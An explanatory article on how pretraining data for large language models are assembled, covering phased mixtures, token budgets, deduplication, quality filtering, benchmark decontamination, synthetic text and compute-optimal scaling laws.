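# Pretraining data for frontier language models: phased mixtures, token budgets, and the growth of STEM and multilingual text

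## What pretraining data are and why their composition matters

Pretraining data are the texts from which a large language model first learns. The model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Before teaching it to answer questions or follow instructions, developers train it on up to trillions of tokens from web pages, books, scientific papers, encyclopaedias and program code. The mixture is the list of these sources and the share of tokens each supplies. Developers used to keep one mixture for the whole training run, but many now divide the run into phases, each with its own mixture and token budget.

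### Predicting the next token

A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers. In training, a program compares the model's probabilities with the token that follows, then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made that token more likely. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of Meta models with 6.7 to 65.2 billion parameters. The peak learning rate was 0.0003 for the two smaller models and 0.00015 for the two larger ones, and it fell to a tenth of its peak over the run.

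Those models use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model (the term is unrelated to data mixtures) uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its developers also report that number, called the active parameters. The distinction matters when comparing models by size. *MiniCPM* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2024) reported a mixture-of-experts model with 4 billion active parameters that performed on a par with a 34-billion-parameter Llama 2.

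Developers measure the success of pretraining by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives each actual next token, averaged over the tokens. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model gives a probability of 1/4 to "really" after "I", then 1/2 to "like", then 1/8 to "chocolate", the negative logarithms in base 2 are 2, 1 and 3 bits, so the loss is 2 bits per token. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, it is 1.39. Undoing the logarithm gives the perplexity, which is 4 here, so the model is on average as uncertain as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. Validation loss is the loss on text that the developers kept out of training, and lower is better.

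Loss per token is misleading when two models split text into tokens differently. The three predicted words, with the spaces before them, take up 22 bytes, and the model needed 6 bits for them, or 0.27 bits per byte. If a second model splits "chocolate" into two tokens with probabilities of 1/4 and 1/2, the word still has a probability of 1/8 and the total is still 6 bits. But those bits are now spread over four tokens instead of three, so the loss drops from 2 to 1.5 bits per token even though the prediction is no better. Bits per byte stays at 0.27, which is why careful comparisons use it. No such correction exists for the choice of test text. A model may predict newspaper prose well and forum posts badly, and a single figure for a pooled sample doesn't show the difference.

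Composition matters because each training update averages over a large batch of tokens, about 4 million for LLaMA. A source that makes up 2% of the batch makes up 2% of the terms in that average, so changing each source's share changes how training adjusts the parameters.

The effect of data composition can be large. Google's Minerva models are PaLM models trained further on 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Touvron and colleagues report that the 62-billion-parameter PaLM solved 4.4% of MATH, a set of school mathematics problems, while the Minerva of the same size solved 27.6%. A PaLM with almost nine times the parameters, but without the extra mathematics, solved only 8.8%. Minerva had more training as well as different training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of composition, but 38.5 billion tokens is a small addition to training runs of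 this size. Simpler word problems depended less on the extra mathematics. LLaMA's largest model, which had no special mathematical training, solved 50.9% of a set of these, close to the 52.4% of the 62-billion-parameter Minerva, but only 10.6% of MATH.

### From pretraining to post-training

Pretraining on broad text comes first and produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, define the next stage, mid-training, as one that keeps the same objective, predicting the next token, but uses a more selective blend of high-quality general text with added mathematics, code, question-and-answer pairs or long documents. The general text is meant to keep the model from losing what it has already learned. Post-training then changes the objective. Developers show the model examples of good answers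 and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, describes post-training there in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as teaching models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless assistants.

Developers use these names less consistently than this order suggests. Tu and colleagues found that "mid-training" meant adding multilingual and long-document data in one developer's report, gradually shifting the data in another's, and lowering the learning rate while introducing a new mixture in a third's. Wolfe (2026), in *Notes on Midtraining*, distinguishes mid-training from continued pretraining, in which a developer takes a finished model, often somebody else's, and trains it further for one field. The two look much alike in practice and differ mostly in whether the original developer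 planned the stage as part of the run.

### The arithmetic of a mixture

Let $w_i$ be the share, or weight, of source $i$ in a phase. The weights sum to 1:

$$\sum_i w_i = 1$$

If the phase has a budget of $D$ tokens, source $i$ supplies $w_i \times D$ of them. Let $U_i$ be the source's unique tokens, those left after the removal of duplicates, each counted once. The number of passes through the source, or epochs, is then

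$$\text{epochs}_i = \frac{w_i \times D}{U_i}$$

A result below 1 means that part of the source goes unused in the phase, while a result above 1 means that documents repeat. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) applies the rule to a small, fact-rich dataset of under a billion tokens mixed into a web collection of more than a trillion. The experimenters copied the small dataset as many times as the formula required, filled the rest of the run with a random sample of the web collection, and shuffled the two together. In a run of 32 billion tokens, a hypothetical weight of 5% for a dataset of half a billion tokens would require 3.2 copies.

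LLaMA's published mixture shows how the formula applies to a large training run. The weights and epochs below come from Touvron and colleagues, for a budget of 1.4 trillion tokens. The other two columns are calculated from these figures.

| Source | Weight | Tokens supplied | Epochs | Implied unique tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 67.0% | 938 billion | 1.10 | 853 billion |
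| C4 (web pages, filtered differently) | 15.0% | 210 billion | 1.06 | 198 billion |
| GitHub (code) | 4.5% | 63 billion | 0.64 | 98 billion |
| Wikipedia | 4.5% | 63 billion | 2.45 | 26 billion |
| Books | 4.5% | 63 billion | 2.23 | 28 billion |
| ArXiv (scientific papers) | 2.5% | 35 billion | 1.06 | 33 billion |
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 2.0% | 28 billion | 1.03 | 27 billion |

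GitHub, Wikipedia and the books have the same weight in the LLaMA mixture, so each supplies the same number of tokens. But the model went through Wikipedia almost two and a half times and never reached about a third of the code. How often a source repeats depends on its size and the token budget as well as its weight. Meta trained the two smaller LLaMA models on 1.0 trillion tokens with the same weights, which reduced Wikipedia to about 1.75 epochs.

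Published tables do not always match the formula. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, lists 410 billion tokens of Common Crawl with a weight of 60% in a training run of 300 billion tokens. That works out to 180 billion tokens, or 0.44 epochs, which matches the table. But for WebText2, a smaller collection of web pages, the paper lists 19 billion tokens, a weight of 22% and 2.9 epochs, while the formula gives 3.5 epochs, a difference too large to be explained by rounding.

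When a run has several phases, a single overall percentage can mislead because it doesn't show when the tokens are used. In a hypothetical run, the main phase has 900 billion tokens, 1% of them mathematics, and the last phase has 100 billion, 30% of them mathematics. The main phase therefore supplies 9 billion tokens of mathematics and the last phase 30 billion. Together these 39 billion tokens are only 3.9% of the run, but more than three quarters of them come in its final tenth. If the mathematics source holds 13 billion unique tokens, the model goes through it three times.

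### From one fixed mixture to planned phases

OpenAI set GPT-3's sampling weights partly by its judgement of data quality. It used less than half of Common Crawl, by far the larger of the two web collections, but repeated WebText2 several times. The weights stayed the same throughout the run. Three years later, LLaMA's largest models had over four times the token budget and used only publicly available sources, but their data proportions were also fixed.

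The change began in 2024 with the learning rate. LLaMA's schedule lowered the rate gradually along a curve matched to the length of the run, so the developer had to choose that length beforehand. Hu and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the company Modelbest, proposed a schedule with a short warm-up, a long stretch at a constant high rate and a quick fall at the end. In tests on a model with 36 million parameters, the loss dropped steeply once the rate began to fall. Spreading the fall over 10% of the tokens was enough for the best result, while 2.5% was too short. They could also return to the model saved before the fall and continue training it at the high rate.

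That last stretch, known as annealing, was an obvious place for better data. Tu and colleagues credit MiniCPM with the finding that using high-quality data while the learning rate falls leads to a better final model. They also report that Meta, in annealing for Llama 3, gave new datasets a weight of 30% and the default mixture 70%. "Annealing" can also mean a short test run with a falling learning rate, which developers use to judge a dataset. Changing only the end of training also lets developers try several endings from one saved model without repeating the whole run. Wolfe describes experiments that varied only the last 10 to 20% of pretraining, leaving out one source at a time to see which benchmark scores fell.

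A late adjustment to pretraining has since become a planned sequence, and developers other than the original one now add to it. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 by continuing to pretrain an existing model, Kimi-K2.5, on a mixture made up mainly of code. Cursor spent most of that computation on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then extended the length to 256,000 in a shorter stage. According to Wolfe, the gains from this continued pretraining carried over into the reinforcement learning that followed.

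### What developers disclose

Developers of the leading closed models, which customers can use but not download, do not publish their data mixtures. Touvron and colleagues wrote in 2023 that most existing models relied on data that were either not public or undocumented, and gave "Books – 2TB" as an example. OpenAI's earlier GPT-3 paper had included a table of sources and weights. Several developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, still publish detailed tables, and most of what outsiders know about mixtures comes from them. Any figure for the share of code or mathematics in the training data of a current GPT or Claude model is a guess unless the developer has released it.

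In a rare disclosure on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the base-model losses of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on held-out code from the company's own codebase. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) said that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) gives the main values as log-perplexities, or natural-logarithm loss per token: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed recent model. These correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively, for the correct next token. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the series. Loss fell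 by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Prediction improved, and recently it improved quickly, but the cause is harder to establish. More computation, a better architecture, cleaner text or a larger share of code could each lower the loss on a test made of code, and OpenAI's figures do not separate these effects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this.

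Ivanov partly tested the suspicion about code in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, which measured the tokenizer-adjusted losses of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on web text, code and miscellaneous text. The three sets of scores correlated strongly. This makes it less likely that the choice of code badly distorts OpenAI's trend, though closed models may differ.

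Base-model loss also doesn't measure what post-training adds. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic responded with its own loss curve on 4 December, but a loss curve shows how well a model predicts, not which data sources it was trained on or how they were weighted. Raschka expects some future gains to come from dull work such as deciding how much code to include in the mixture, and neither company's curve shows that amount.

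## From raw web pages to sorted pools of text

The "web pages" row in a mixture table covers only a small fraction of the pages the developer collected, and each step that removes pages also discards some good text. For MAI-Base-1, the base model behind Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft crawled about 1.2 trillion pages. Filters for policy, adult content and blocklisted sites left 794 billion. Removing exact duplicates left 423 billion, and removing near-duplicates left 190 billion, 73 billion of them in English. Quality filters then reduced the English pages to a general pool of 4.6 billion, alongside separate pools for science and code.

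### Extracting the text

A crawler saves a page as HTML, the markup that a browser displays as a readable page. Much of it is menus, advertisements and footers. *Pulpie*, by Minhas and Nigam (2026) of Feyn Labs, which makes an extraction tool, reports that such boilerplate makes up 70% of the blocks on a typical page. Simple extractors find the main text with rules about page structure, while newer ones use a small language model to label each block. Feyn estimates that cleaning a billion pages costs $7,900 with its own model and $159,000 with a rival of about the same accuracy, so the choice of extractor depends partly on budget.

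Extraction tends to lose formatting that carries meaning. Websites encode equations in many ways, and Microsoft AI found that off-the-shelf extractors often drop the formula or code and keep the sentences around it. For science pages, it built an extractor that splits each page into sections and has a language model mark each section "keep" or "remove", so the model cannot add any words. For Wikipedia, Microsoft kept the raw markup, which gave better training results than cleaned text even though it is about three times as long.

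Many papers, books and manuals exist online only as PDF files. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company prepared 23.8 trillion training tokens for Beam, an open-weight model with 23.4 billion active parameters. A large part of the corpus came from PDFs, which a vision-language model transcribed from page images. On blank or faded pages, such a model can get stuck in a loop, repeating one line or counting upwards. Reflection's loop detector caught 99.3% of severe cases and wrongly flagged 0.06% of clean pages. The company dropped a whole document if more than a tenth of its pages contained loops or if the transcription model's average confidence fell below 0.8. The confidence rule probably affects old and badly scanned works the most.

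### Removing duplicates

Exact duplicates are easy to find. A program computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each document's text and keeps one document per fingerprint. This step alone cut Reflection's 245 billion pages to 97 billion. But changing a single date changes the fingerprint, so copies with small differences survive.

Comparing every pair among 97 billion documents would take almost 5 × 10²¹ comparisons. Developers avoid this with MinHash, a method that replaces each document with a short list of numbers. The program first breaks a document into all its overlapping sequences of, say, five words. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of sequences from two documents, their similarity is the share of all the sequences that both contain:

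$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A hash function then assigns each sequence a number that looks random but is always the same for the same sequence, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each document. Every sequence in the two documents combined has the same chance of receiving the smallest number. If both documents contain the sequence that receives it, their minimums match, and otherwise they differ. The probability of a match is therefore $J$. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a list of minimums, called a signature, and the fraction of positions where two signatures agree estimates the documents' similarity.

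Signatures still leave too many pairs to compare, so the program splits each one into groups and looks only at documents that agree on every number in at least one group. The tutorial *Pretraining data curation* gives the settings for FineWeb, an open collection of 15 trillion tokens of English web text, as 112 hashes in 14 groups of 8. The chance that a pair becomes a candidate is then

$$P = 1 - (1 - J^8)^{14}$$

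This works out to 5% for documents with a similarity of 0.5, 77% at 0.75 and over 99.9% at 0.9. The percentage rises steeply but has no sharp cutoff, so a few merely related documents become candidates and some close copies get through.

Reflection AI therefore used MinHash as a first pass, then checked the candidate duplicates by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. It sometimes skipped this check for very long documents and highly repetitive clusters to save computation, accepting that some texts would be wrongly removed.

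Microsoft also looks for pages built from one template, such as thousands of online calculators, and for documents that people wrote independently but that mean nearly the same thing, which is common among answers to standard programming exercises. It keeps only a few from each cluster because, it says, large models memorise repeated text and learn little from further tokens once they have used up the new material in a corpus. It reports consistent gains from strict deduplication, both in pretraining measures and in later reasoning tests.

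Microsoft AI ranks all its datasets and, when two contain the same document, keeps it only in the higher-ranked one. This complicates experiments on the value of a source. A low-ranked dataset can look worthless because its best pages were kept only in a higher-ranked one, and a change to one dataset can move text out of another without adding any new text overall.

### Filters and Beam's funnel

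The remaining pages include spam, product listings and fragments. Heuristic filters remove many of them with simple rules about word counts, the share of digits, repeated lines or lines that end in an ellipsis. The rules take little enough compute to run on every page. They also penalise pages full of equations or code, so Reflection sorted its pages into mathematics, code, other science and general English before filtering, and chose separate rules for each.

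To choose them, Reflection had a language model score several thousand sample documents per subject from 0 to 4. It then measured how much each possible rule raised the average score for the text it removed:

$$e = \frac{\bar{q}_{\text{kept}} - \bar{q}_{\text{all}}}{r}$$

Here $\bar{q}$ is the average score, weighted by tokens, and $r$ is the fraction of tokens removed. A hypothetical rule that deletes 20% of the tokens and raises the average from 1.5 to 1.7 has an efficiency of 1, while deleting pages at random has an expected efficiency of zero. Staff inspected what the leading rules would delete, applied one, and searched again on the remaining text. They repeated this until further rules gained too little.

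The table shows how many trillion tokens remained after each stage. The counts start after exact deduplication and exclude non-English pages, which Reflection processed separately. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Subject | At the start | After near-duplicate removal | After heuristic filters | After quality classifiers | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 35% |
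| Code | 2.42 | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 19% |
| Other science | 6.91 | 3.99 | 3.38 | 2.29 | 33% |
| General English | 100.82 | 46.96 | 14.87 | 6.69 | 7% |
| Total | 111.0 | 52.7 | 19.5 | 9.7 | 9% |

Near-duplicates made up more than half of the starting text. The rules then removed 63% of what was left, and the classifiers removed half of the remainder. Mathematics did not go through a quality classifier. General English shrank far more than mathematics, code and science, so the combined share of those three subjects rose from 9% of the pool to 31%. Filtering had therefore changed the composition substantially before Reflection assigned any mixture weights.

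Reflection ran an experiment to decide how much general English text to keep in the final cut. It divided the text into twenty equal tiers by classifier score and trained small models on varying numbers of the top tiers. The smallest models did best with the top three tiers, while the largest tested did best with the top six. Beam was to be larger and train for much longer, so Reflection kept nine tiers, or 45% of the tokens. Some of the discarded 55% might well be useful to a bigger model, since the right cut-off depends on the size of the training run as well as on the text.

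### How well quality classifiers agree

A quality classifier is a small model trained on labelled examples to score pages. Developers use small models because running a large one over billions of pages would cost too much. Typically, a large model labels a sample of pages, and the small one is trained to reproduce those labels. For example, FineWeb-Edu is a 1.3-trillion-token subset of FineWeb, selected for educational value by a classifier trained on scores from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

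Reflection compared two popular classifiers, from FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, with two of its own. DCLM is an open project for comparing ways of curating data. Its classifier and one of Reflection's use fastText, a fast classification method. The first two rows below give the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen good document above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last row is a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

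| Test | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu | Reflection, fastText | Reflection, in-house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages | 0.595 | 0.664 | 0.850 | 0.949 |
| Hand-picked difficult pages | 0.648 | 0.517 | 0.746 | 0.913 |
| Ranking of about 100 documents | 0.017 | 0.371 | 0.687 | 0.878 |

The two open classifiers perform close to chance in several of these tests, and DCLM's ranking is almost unrelated to the reference ranking. But the comparison favours Reflection. A language model using Reflection's prompt decided which ordinary pages were good, and both of the company's classifiers learned from that model's labels. The difficult pages included well-written texts on taboo subjects, which a classifier for educational value would not necessarily score highly. The low agreement shows that developers define "quality" differently, but not which definition produces better models.

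To test this more directly, Reflection AI sorted one fixed English corpus with each classifier, repeated the higher tiers on the same schedule, and trained a series of models on each version. Averaged over the series, models trained on the version sorted with DCLM's classifier would have needed 35% more computation to predict held-out web text as well as those trained on the version sorted with the in-house classifier. The classifiers ranked in the same order as in the tests that needed less computation. This is much better evidence than the agreement scores, though Reflection also chose the held-out text.

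Other developers handle the disagreement by combining scores from several classifiers. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models, a university institute in Abu Dhabi, describes six fully open models. Its team scored 6.75 trillion tokens of web text with three open classifiers, including FineWeb-Edu's, and gave each document the highest of its three scores. A page therefore needs only one high score to reach the top pool, which protects unusual documents but also lets in any page that a single classifier overrates.

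A strict, precise classifier can also discard too much good text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that an early classifier with 180 million parameters was fast and seldom passed a bad page, but rejected so many useful mathematics pages that the developers dropped it. They replaced it with a lenient filter followed by a classifier with 8 billion parameters. The new pipeline yielded 177 billion tokens of mathematics from the web. That is three times as many as the larger of the two public collections they compared it with, though the higher yield doesn't show that the extra pages are equally good.

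Some nonsense passes every check of this kind. Website owners use a program named Nepenthes to trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports finding 36 of these pages in two of FineWeb's crawls. One remained in the finished collection of more than 443 million documents. It contained phrases such as "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population", yet FineWeb's language filter classified the page as English with 98.5% confidence. One page is harmless, but it shows that the filters measure how a text looks, so a fluent page of false statements would be even harder to catch.

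### Removing benchmark answers

Developers test models on public sets of questions called benchmarks, which are widely copied on the web, often with solutions. If a model has seen the questions in training, its score partly measures memory. Microsoft AI found many copies of nearly every benchmark on GitHub, the code-hosting site. These copies produced odd results in its experiments, such as coding data that seemed to improve a model's knowledge of obscure facts.

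Decontamination is the search for such copies. Reflection splits each test item into overlapping sequences of 13 tokens and deletes any training document that contains at least 30% of them. A 62-token question has 50 such sequences, so a document that copies 27 consecutive tokens of it contains 15 of them and is deleted. Because the threshold is a share of the question and not of the document, the method also catches a question copied into a long web page. It can miss paraphrases, since changing every thirteenth token leaves no sequence intact, and it misses translations, which share no sequences with the original.

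For the programming problems in its mid-training data, Reflection also compared their meanings with those of test tasks and had a language model check whether a training solution would solve a test task with only mechanical changes. Microsoft removes all pages from huggingface.co, where researchers share datasets, and from its mirrors, and deletes passages that overlap closely with test items. It still calls its methods imperfect and relies on private tests for its own decisions. Decontamination also removes some legitimate text, because a page that discusses a well-known puzzle may quote it in full.

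### Marin's 200 pools

Unlike Reflection and Microsoft, which started from raw pages, the Marin project starts from datasets that others have already cleaned. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes the project's open-source pipeline, which began with 18.71 billion documents (25.25 trillion tokens) from 152 open datasets. Most of the volume comes from a handful of organisations, including the research institute AI2, the chipmaker NVIDIA, the company Hugging Face and an EU language technology project. Smaller sources contribute books, mathematics problems and vector illustrations.

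Many of these datasets come from the same crawls, so Marin removes duplicates across all of them, a total of 2.33 billion documents or 2.13 trillion tokens. This is 8% of the text, compared with 53% at the corresponding stage for Beam, probably because the producers had already removed most of the duplicates within each dataset. Marin also removes text that shares 13-word sequences with benchmarks, which is another 13.66 billion tokens, or about 0.05% of the total. This decontamination has to cover files labelled "train" too, since they may contain test questions from an existing benchmark.

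Marin then sorts the remaining text before deciding what to leave out. One model groups the documents by similarity into 40 topics, without a predefined list of subjects. A second model assigns each document to one of five quality bands, with separate thresholds for code, prose and mathematics so that each kind of text is judged by its own standard. This produces 200 pools, and more than 1,000 small training runs help determine how often to draw from each. Held thinks some of the lower-quality text is still useful because much of a model's later input will be messy. With the pools, Marin can draw rarely from weak text instead of discarding it, as a quality cutoff would.

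Other teams use topic labels for the same purpose. The K2-Horizon team labelled its web documents by topic and format, with 24 categories of each, and Microsoft runs seven classifiers for scientific subjects. With these labels, a team can raise the share of physics lectures without also raising the share of everything else that scores well.

Marin records where each dataset came from, usually down to the exact version, and downloads it again when needed instead of republishing it. If an author withdraws a work, later copies of the corpus won't include it. This respects the author, but it also means nobody can reproduce an earlier run exactly.

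### The dispute over text written by models

Filters can only choose among existing documents, but a language model can also rewrite them or write new ones. Developers disagree about whether such synthetic data belong in pretraining. One reason for using them is a shortage of new text. In *Generative Data Refinement*, a Google DeepMind paper, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) note that training datasets are growing faster than new text appears on the indexed web. Much more text has been written but not published openly, and private details make it risky to use. The paper proposes having a generative model turn this text into usable training data.

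K2-Horizon is the largest openly documented case of synthetic pretraining. The corpus for four of its models contains 22 trillion tokens, and the team's pipelines supplied about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. Two open models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, generated solutions to some 250 million mathematics problems. GPT-OSS also generated 259 million programming tasks and rewrote worked solutions as study guides, interviews and debates. Few texts on the web show someone reasoning through a problem at length, including the failed attempts. The Institute of Foundation Models argues that training a base model on many such texts makes it a better starting point for reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning builds on what the model can already produce.

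The paper identifies repetition as the main danger, because a model that receives the same request a million times writes much the same thing each time. The team therefore combined 1,304 programming concepts with random snippets of real code and millions of settings for difficulty, style and subject. They then checked variety by measuring how well the output compressed, since repetitive text compresses better. Even so, 73% of the programming tasks ended by wishing the reader good luck, which the team had to remove. Computer programs had generated over 80% of the mathematics problems, many of which required only checking whether a large number was prime.

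The team left most of the solutions unchecked. It argues that discarding a whole solution over one error would waste good training data and reduce variety, because each token is a separate example of what follows the text before it. A solution containing "2+2=5" gives the model one wrong example and thousands of sound ones. This is convincing for isolated errors, but an early mistake in a proof can make every later step wrong too.

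Microsoft kept model-written text out of both pretraining and mid-training. It scored pages with an AI-text detector and excluded domains where staff found a lot of such text. Microsoft believes a model should learn its capabilities from human knowledge. It acknowledges that imitating another model is quicker, but argues that abilities acquired this way are harder to steer and less robust during long reinforcement learning. Microsoft did use language models to judge, sort and trim its documents.

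On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, K2-Horizon's largest model scored 92.5% after mid-training, and MAI-Thinking-1 scored 94.5% after reinforcement learning. Both approaches can evidently produce models that are strong at mathematics, but these two models differ in size, token budget and almost everything else, so their scores don't show which approach works better.

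Smaller controlled experiments are more informative. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on up to a trillion tokens. Its method learns how documents in the original corpus relate to one another, then uses those relations to generate new documents. With equal computation, adding these documents consistently beat repeating the original ones, and it gave a good part of the improvement that 20 times as much unique text would have given. The model that generated the documents learned from the same corpus, so the improvement didn't come from copying a stronger model. This counts against the view that synthetic text can only pass on another model's abilities. The result doesn't test Microsoft's claim about robustness in later training, and K2-Horizon's data, unlike the data in this experiment, came from other developers' finished models.

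Small-scale experiments also support rewriting existing pages. The AliceAI developers rewrote about a tenth of their mathematics pages as textbook passages, dialogues and new problems, keeping the definitions and reasoning steps complete, and found statistically significant gains in small training runs. But the results depend heavily on how the text is made. Datology AI, which sells data curation, found good synthetic text difficult and potentially very expensive to make, and harder still to make useful for larger models, though its own rephrased dataset beat the public alternatives it tested. According to the blog post *Synthetic data needs recipes not bigger generators*, the study behind FinePhrase, an open synthetic dataset of 486 billion tokens, found that using a larger model to write the text was not the way to improve it. The evidence is enough to reject the general claim that synthetic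 text harms pretraining, but it is still unknown whether 10 trillion tokens of it would beat the best available human text in a full-size run.

### How much better data have contributed

Extraction, filtering and deduplication have all improved since GPT-2, and so have model designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effects of better data from those of better model designs. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe (architecture, optimiser and training settings) and a public text corpus, then trained models using combinations of recipes and corpora from different years. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the corpora from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection selected by a classifier.

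With a training budget of $10^{19}$ floating-point operations (FLOPs), better data improved compute efficiency 12.0-fold, meaning that the old data would need 12 times the computation to reach the same score. Better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. Adding a data effect and a recipe effect accounted for 88% of the variation in scores, so the newer corpora helped old recipes about as much as new ones.

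The budget is tiny by current standards. A common estimate is six operations per active parameter per token, which makes $10^{19}$ FLOPs enough to train a model of 300 million parameters on about 5.6 billion tokens. By the same estimate, Beam's pretraining took over 300,000 times as much compute. At the small budget, even OpenWebText is large enough to avoid much repetition, so the experiment mostly measures the quality of later corpora and misses the benefit of their size. It also understates the value of recipes because, as Patel and Han acknowledge, much work on architecture and optimisers went into making very large runs possible, and small runs don't show that benefit.

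They also expect data quality to matter less for large models, which have enough capacity for mediocre text as well as good. Reflection's finding that larger models did better with more quality tiers is consistent with this. Patel and Han add that strict filtering leaves so little text that a long training run must repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger, lower-quality corpus. But Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* that, with an adjusted training recipe, up to ten passes through a strictly filtered dataset could beat one pass through a dataset ten times its size.

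The choice of tests is another limit. Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, because comparing losses would have been unfair to models trained on different text. Microsoft avoids such tests during pretraining, partly because small models often can't yet handle the multiple-choice format. Some of the later corpora may also have an advantage that wouldn't carry over to harder work. UltraFineWeb's classifier learned to pick text that had raised models' performance in earlier trials, and newer crawls contain more leaked test questions. Either could inflate the 12.0, but nobody has measured by how much.

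Even a precise figure would measure how much computation curation saves, not whether it improves the best performance a model can reach. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, show that when the uncurated training data and the target pose the same prediction task, curation helps a model reach its best performance sooner but cannot improve that performance. Curation can improve it only when the tasks differ, as when a general web crawl has to prepare a model for advanced mathematics. They propose checking for this difference before curating any data, by training a baseline on the uncurated text and comparing its loss on that text with its loss on the target.

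## How many tokens to train on, and how often to repeat them

After sorting its text into pools, a developer has to decide how many tokens to train on. With a fixed amount of computation, it can train a larger model on fewer tokens or a smaller model on more. Good text is scarce in some subjects, so a run of tens of trillions of tokens has to repeat some of it, and the model usually learns less from a repeated token than from a new one.

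### The compute-optimal budget

Developers find this balance with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many small training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022, and it takes its name from their model Chinchilla:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the loss on held-out text, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The other symbols are constants that researchers estimate from the small runs. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because the next word of a text is never fully predictable (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*). The second term is the loss added by having too small a model, and the third is the loss added by having too little data. $A$ and $B$ set the size of these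 terms, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink as the model and the dataset grow.

The computation $C$, in FLOPs, follows the rule of six operations per parameter for each token:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about two (one multiplication and one addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four.

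If $C$ is fixed, doubling the model halves the number of tokens. The loss is lowest where a slightly larger model would save exactly as much in the second term as the lost tokens would add to the third, which happens when $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, fitted the formula to the Chinchilla study's runs on the web collection C4. They obtained $E = 1.87$, $A = 521$, $B = 1488$ and a value of 0.353 for both exponents. With equal exponents, the condition simplifies to

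$$\frac{D}{N} = \left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{1/\alpha} \approx 20$$

The best token budget is about 20 tokens per parameter at any level of compute. With ten times the compute, the number of parameters and the number of tokens should each grow by a factor of about 3.2.

Chinchilla was the main test of this advice. It had 70 billion parameters and beat DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter Gopher, using similar computation but four times as much data. The well-known figure of 20 tokens per parameter is not firm. Muennighoff and colleagues note that, for a compute budget the size of Gopher's, one of the Chinchilla study's methods gives an optimal size of 40 billion parameters on one web collection, while another gives 73 billion on C4. These sizes correspond to 60 and 18 tokens per parameter.

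### Why developers train for longer

The Chinchilla calculation counts only the cost of training. Once a model is in use, each token it reads or writes costs about $2N$ operations, since it makes predictions without adjusting its parameters. If it processes $T$ tokens in use, the total cost is

$$6ND + 2NT$$

A smaller model reduces both terms, and the developer can use the saved training compute to train on more tokens. When $T$ is large, a slightly higher loss is worth accepting for a model that takes much less compute to run. Reinforcement learning strengthens the case for a smaller model, because the model must generate huge amounts of text before any customer uses it.

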